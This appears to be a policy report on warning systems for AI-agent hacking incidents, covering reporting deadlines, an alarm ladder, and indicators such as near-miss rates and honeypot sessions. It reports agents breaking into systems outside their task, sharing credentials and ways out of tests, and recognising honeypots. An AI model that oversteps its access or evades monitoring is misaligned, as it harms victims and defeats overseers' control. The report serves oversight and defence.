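The two state laws could still change, because a December 2025 executive order directed the US Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but the cybersecurity agency CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and moved its target to May 2026. A monitoring body should check that the rule is in force before relying on CIRCIA reports.

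The wiki incident is a good test of whether these rules would reveal a near miss. Nobody was hurt and the agents stole nothing, so none of the EU deadlines clearly applies. OpenAI did file a report with the Commission, but the Commission won't say when. One clause of California's definition doesn't require injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could easily argue that messages on a wiki don't meet that standard. CIRCIA wouldn't apply, because the wiki wasn't critical infrastructure.

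The break-in to Artifactory, OpenAI's package store, is a harder case. Responders saw signs of it on 27 June and found the full extent on 5 July. It happened inside the company's own network, and it isn't obvious that this was "serious" in the legal sense. Suppose OpenAI had decided that it was, and that every rule had applied. The reports would have been due on these dates:

| Rule | Counting from 27 June | Counting from 5 July |
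|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 30 June | 8 July |
| EU code, 5 days | 2 July | 10 July |
| OpenAI's own procedure, 6 business days | 7 July | 13 July |
| California, 15 days | 12 July | 20 July |

The first data left Hugging Face on 11 July. California's reporting deadline would have fallen too late, whichever of the two dates it was counted from, and the EU's would have fallen one day before the data left if counted from the second date. New York's 72-hour deadline is the only legal one that would have fallen at least three days before, counted from either date. Public warnings came a median of 23 days before past attacks, and a 15-day limit would use up about two-thirds of that time.

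An early report would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. Reports under the EU code go to the AI Office and national authorities, not to the public, so Hugging Face would have learned nothing from the report unless an official had contacted the company.

A law could close much of this gap by requiring companies to report any unauthorised access by their agents to a system outside the task, whether or not it caused harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident broadly enough to include events that could have caused harm. Aviation offers a model. Since 1976, pilots in the United States have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and they usually avoid a penalty if the mistake was unintentional. Under a reporting law, AI companies would probably send in many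 trivial cases. A short standard form that recorded the number of runs as well as the number of oversteps would make these cases useful for calculating rates.

### Investigations in Europe and early access in the United States

The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October, partly to find out whether the agents had hit any organisations in the EU. Officially, it is still assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incomplete information.

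The Act may not cover these incidents. It exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers hacks that happened during testing (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The duty to report serious incidents also starts only when a provider puts a model on the market, and OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was never released. But about 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, so the Commission may be able to argue that the duty applies because of that model. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

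Whatever happens in these two cases, the Commission has become a better source of early signs. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Commission's AI Office was due to gain 38 staff and can interview companies' employees. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the Commission sent requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia in August. Employees and users can also report suspected violations through confidential channels, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). Such a channel would have been useful to an OpenAI engineer who disagreed with the decision of 27 June.

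The United States has relied more on early access. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before their release. The order rules out a licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government has created one in practice. In June, the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

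Thirty days is much longer than the week AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It would give the government time to run cyber ranges and warn software makers before attackers could use a model. But a 30-day period before release doesn't cover a model that a company only uses internally, like the main one in the Hugging Face intrusion. As of early November, the government was also refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders couldn't use its results as an indicator.

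### When acting pays

Once a forecaster has a probability, a simple rule helps to decide what to do with it. A measure pays if the probability of an incident multiplied by the loss that the measure would avert is greater than its cost:

*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a measure costs $2 million and would prevent $30 million in losses if an incident occurred. It is worth its cost when the probability of the incident is above 2 divided by 30, or about 6.7%. *L* includes only the loss that the measure prevents. If the incident would cost $100 million and the measure would reduce that to $70 million, *L* is $30 million.

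The earlier example of a sign with a likelihood ratio of 4 raised a 2% monthly probability to about 7.5%, just enough to justify this measure. Over 1,000 months with 20 incidents, the results of different policies would be:

| When to act | Months of action | Total cost | Incidents covered | Loss averted | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| every month | 1,000 | $2,000 million | 20 | $600 million | −$1,400 million |
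| after one sign | 212 | $424 million | 16 | $480 million | +$56 million |
| after two independent signs | 52 | $104 million | about 13 | $384 million | +$280 million |

Waiting for a second sign misses about three more incidents but costs much less overall, provided the second sign arrives in time. Waiting would be the wrong policy for a cheap measure, though. An extra review of security logs that costs $20,000 and would prevent $2 million in losses from an incident pays for itself if the chance of an incident is above 1%, so it would be worth doing even at the base rate.

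The probability also has to be that of the loss the measure would prevent. A 7.5% chance of a large incident somewhere doesn't mean a 7.5% chance for each company. If an incident would reach one company in 100, the chance for a typical company is 0.075%, and the $2 million measure isn't nearly worth its cost. A company that runs the product under attack faces a far higher risk. A national agency can use the full 7.5% if its measure, such as getting a software maker to issue an urgent fix, would protect every victim.

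### A ladder with three levels

Alarm levels link probabilities to decisions made in advance. The thresholds below come from the cost rule. Taking exposed servers offline for a weekend might cost a large organisation $200,000 and avert $5 million in losses, which gives a threshold of 4%. The $2 million measure gives roughly 7%. Disconnecting a main network for several days might cost $20 million and avert $100 million, which gives 20%. These amounts are invented, so each organisation should replace them with its own.

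| Level | Trigger | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Watch** | one trigger from the watch list, or a 4% chance of a severe incident within a month | duty analyst at the monitoring body | contact the source within a day; look for a second sign with a different cause; ask owners of exposed machines to patch them |
| **Warning** | two triggers with different causes, or a 7% chance | head of the monitoring body | alert AI companies and national cyber agencies the same day; ask laboratories to pause hacking tests that could reach the internet; urge users of the threatened product to patch it within hours or take it offline |
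| **Emergency** | agents confirmed to be breaking into systems outside their task, or a 20% chance | one named person at the company or agency that can stop them | stop the runs or close the accounts; cancel stolen credentials; tell the victims |

The percentages refer to severe incidents because broad campaigns already have an estimated base rate of 4% to 25% a month, which would keep the ladder at Watch or above all the time.

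Declaring an Emergency doesn't require a forecast, because by then someone has seen the agents operating. OpenAI's alert of 27 June would have qualified as an Emergency once responders had confirmed what the agents were doing.

A Watch should lapse after 14 days and a Warning after seven unless the owner renews it in writing with a reason. Otherwise nobody has an incentive to lower the level, and people get used to it being raised. The body should also record how each alarm ended, so that it can count false alarms, which most existing studies don't do.

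### Why people don't act on warnings they have seen

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter studied Japan's 1941 attack on the US fleet in Hawaii. She found that American officials had plenty of signals but had to pick them out of a much larger amount of irrelevant or misleading information, much of which pointed to attacks elsewhere. The signals became obvious only after the attack, when people knew what to look for.

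Some of the failures she describes were more ordinary. On 27 November Washington warned commanders to expect hostile action. The Army's commander in Hawaii reported that he had ordered an alert against sabotage only, but nobody in Washington corrected him. This was the Army's lowest alert level, which it called Alert 1, while the Navy used 1 for its highest. On the morning of the attack, radar operators detected a large group of aircraft almost an hour before the first bombs fell. An officer told them not to worry, because he was expecting American bombers from the same direction.

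A known, harmless activity could explain what the operators saw, as with the network scan during OpenAI's hacking test on 27 June. Requiring responders to check that explanation before accepting it is a useful precaution. For instance, they could ask whether the test was supposed to scan that network. The two sets of alert numbers are a good reason to name alarm levels with words.

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to alarms after too many false ones. In 2013 a new detection system at the US retailer Target flagged malware on the company's network before the thieves sent any card data out. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that a monitoring team in India passed the alerts to Target's security centre in Minneapolis, which did not act. The thieves took 40 million card numbers. Target later said that its staff had looked at the activity and decided that it didn't need immediate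 follow-up. Such a decision is easy to understand when staff receive hundreds of alerts a day. A monitoring body can reduce this problem by combining signs before it contacts anyone and by sending few Warnings.

People can also fail to act on a warning they believe because acting would cost their company money. Suppose the $2 million measure is a pause in an AI company's tests, and the company would bear only $3 million of the $30 million in avoidable losses. The company would then gain from pausing only if the probability of an incident were above 67%, ten times the threshold for society. Fines, liability and bad publicity bring the two thresholds closer, which is probably the best argument for the EU's penalties.

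Companies do sometimes accept the disruption of a pause. Mowshowitz recounts that after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and kept a larger run on hold, with Altman citing "various degrees of misalignment" in its unreleased models. OpenAI's leaders made that decision after a public incident, and it would have been much harder for an engineer on call on a Saturday to make.

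The person who sees a warning needs the authority to stop the activity, or a quick route to someone who has it. Before WannaCry, NHS Digital could tell hospitals to patch their systems but couldn't make them. OpenAI's disclosure procedure lets overruled employees appeal to senior leaders, but only about whether to publish a case. Stopping a run needs a faster rule. The simplest is that any responder can pause a run for 24 hours without asking, and only a named executive can restart it early. Some pauses will be unnecessary, but a day's delay usually does far less harm than an intrusion.

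### Attackers who adapt and companies that manage their numbers

Publishing indicators shows attackers what to avoid. An attacker who knew that 20 similar adverts would trigger a Warning could stop at 19 or post none. The evidence for this concern is good, since one hacking agent recognised 97% of common honeypots once it had a list of clues.

Some indicators are hard for attackers to change, though. They have no control over how many servers lack a patch or how well an open-weight model does on a cyber range, and publishing these figures helps defenders most. Indicators that depend on attackers' carelessness need more protection. A monitoring body can publish the monthly number of agents on its honeypots but keep the honeypots' locations and tests secret. It can also show the exact triggers to a few outside reviewers and publish them a year later, so others can check that it didn't change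 them after the fact. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the best attackers will still learn something, but they are also the most likely to avoid honeypots already.

Companies can influence the numbers too, and they have more to gain from it. One example involves a different measure, the speed of Anthropic's research. In August the company's public report described a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less certain. METR calculated from the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's statement was accurate, and the company thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low. But people who read only the public version would have got a different impression.

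Near-miss rates would be even easier to manipulate. A company could lower its rate by adding thousands of harmless runs to the total, defining an overstep narrowly or looking less carefully. It might also conclude from the Commission's plans that only companies that disclose incidents get investigated.

Three changes would make this harder. Evaluators inside the company could recalculate the rate from the original records, using a definition shared by all companies. They could also plant harmless fake oversteps and see how many the company reports. If it reports 10 of 20 planted cases and 40 real ones, the true number of real cases is probably closer to 80. Finally, regulators could penalise late or missing reports much more heavily than high counts. The Decoder notes that METR wants outside investigators to be able to rerun the models involved, interview staff and search the training data.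 Companies could still make themselves look somewhat better than they are, but they would have to mislead several people with access to the evidence.

### The watch list

A monitoring body should change the triggers below only on a date announced in advance. Any one of them is enough to set the alert level to Watch, unless the Emergency trigger also applies. The last row measures exposure and mainly shows where to patch first.

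| Indicator | Source | Frequency | Trigger | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses per 1,000 runs | AI companies, with checks by embedded evaluators | weekly | the rate doubles, or an agent reaches an outside system without permission | the company's head of security |
| Messages between agents, by severity | the same | weekly | agents share credentials or a way out of a test | the company's incident lead |
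| Outages of internal systems | AI companies | after each outage | agents were using the system heavily for no known reason | responder on call |
| Open-weight models on cyber ranges | AISI and its US counterpart | each major release | one solves Zero Energy | the body's lead forecaster |
| Attacks on defended ranges | AISI, Irregular | each major release | a model succeeds while a security team tries to stop it | the body's lead forecaster |
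| Confirmed autonomous intrusions | security companies, national cyber agencies | monthly, with revisions | ten in a quarter after three in the previous one | intrusion analyst |
| Agent sessions on honeypots | the body's own decoys, sensor operators | monthly | the corrected number doubles and stays there for two months | intrusion analyst |
| Stolen accounts used for hacking | large AI providers | monthly | the number doubles within a quarter | contact person for AI providers |
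| Flaws exploited within seven days | VulnCheck | monthly | twice as many as in the same months a year earlier | vulnerability analyst |
| Zero-days used in attacks | Google Threat Intelligence Group | at each update | 20 or more in a month | vulnerability analyst |
| Adverts for exploits and access | criminal forums | daily | unrelated sellers offer exploits for one product, or one seller offers dozens of victims | forum analyst |
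| Machines open to a newly announced flaw | sensor operators, internet scans | daily after a serious warning | more than 1,000 machines that an attacker could take over remotely | national cyber agency |
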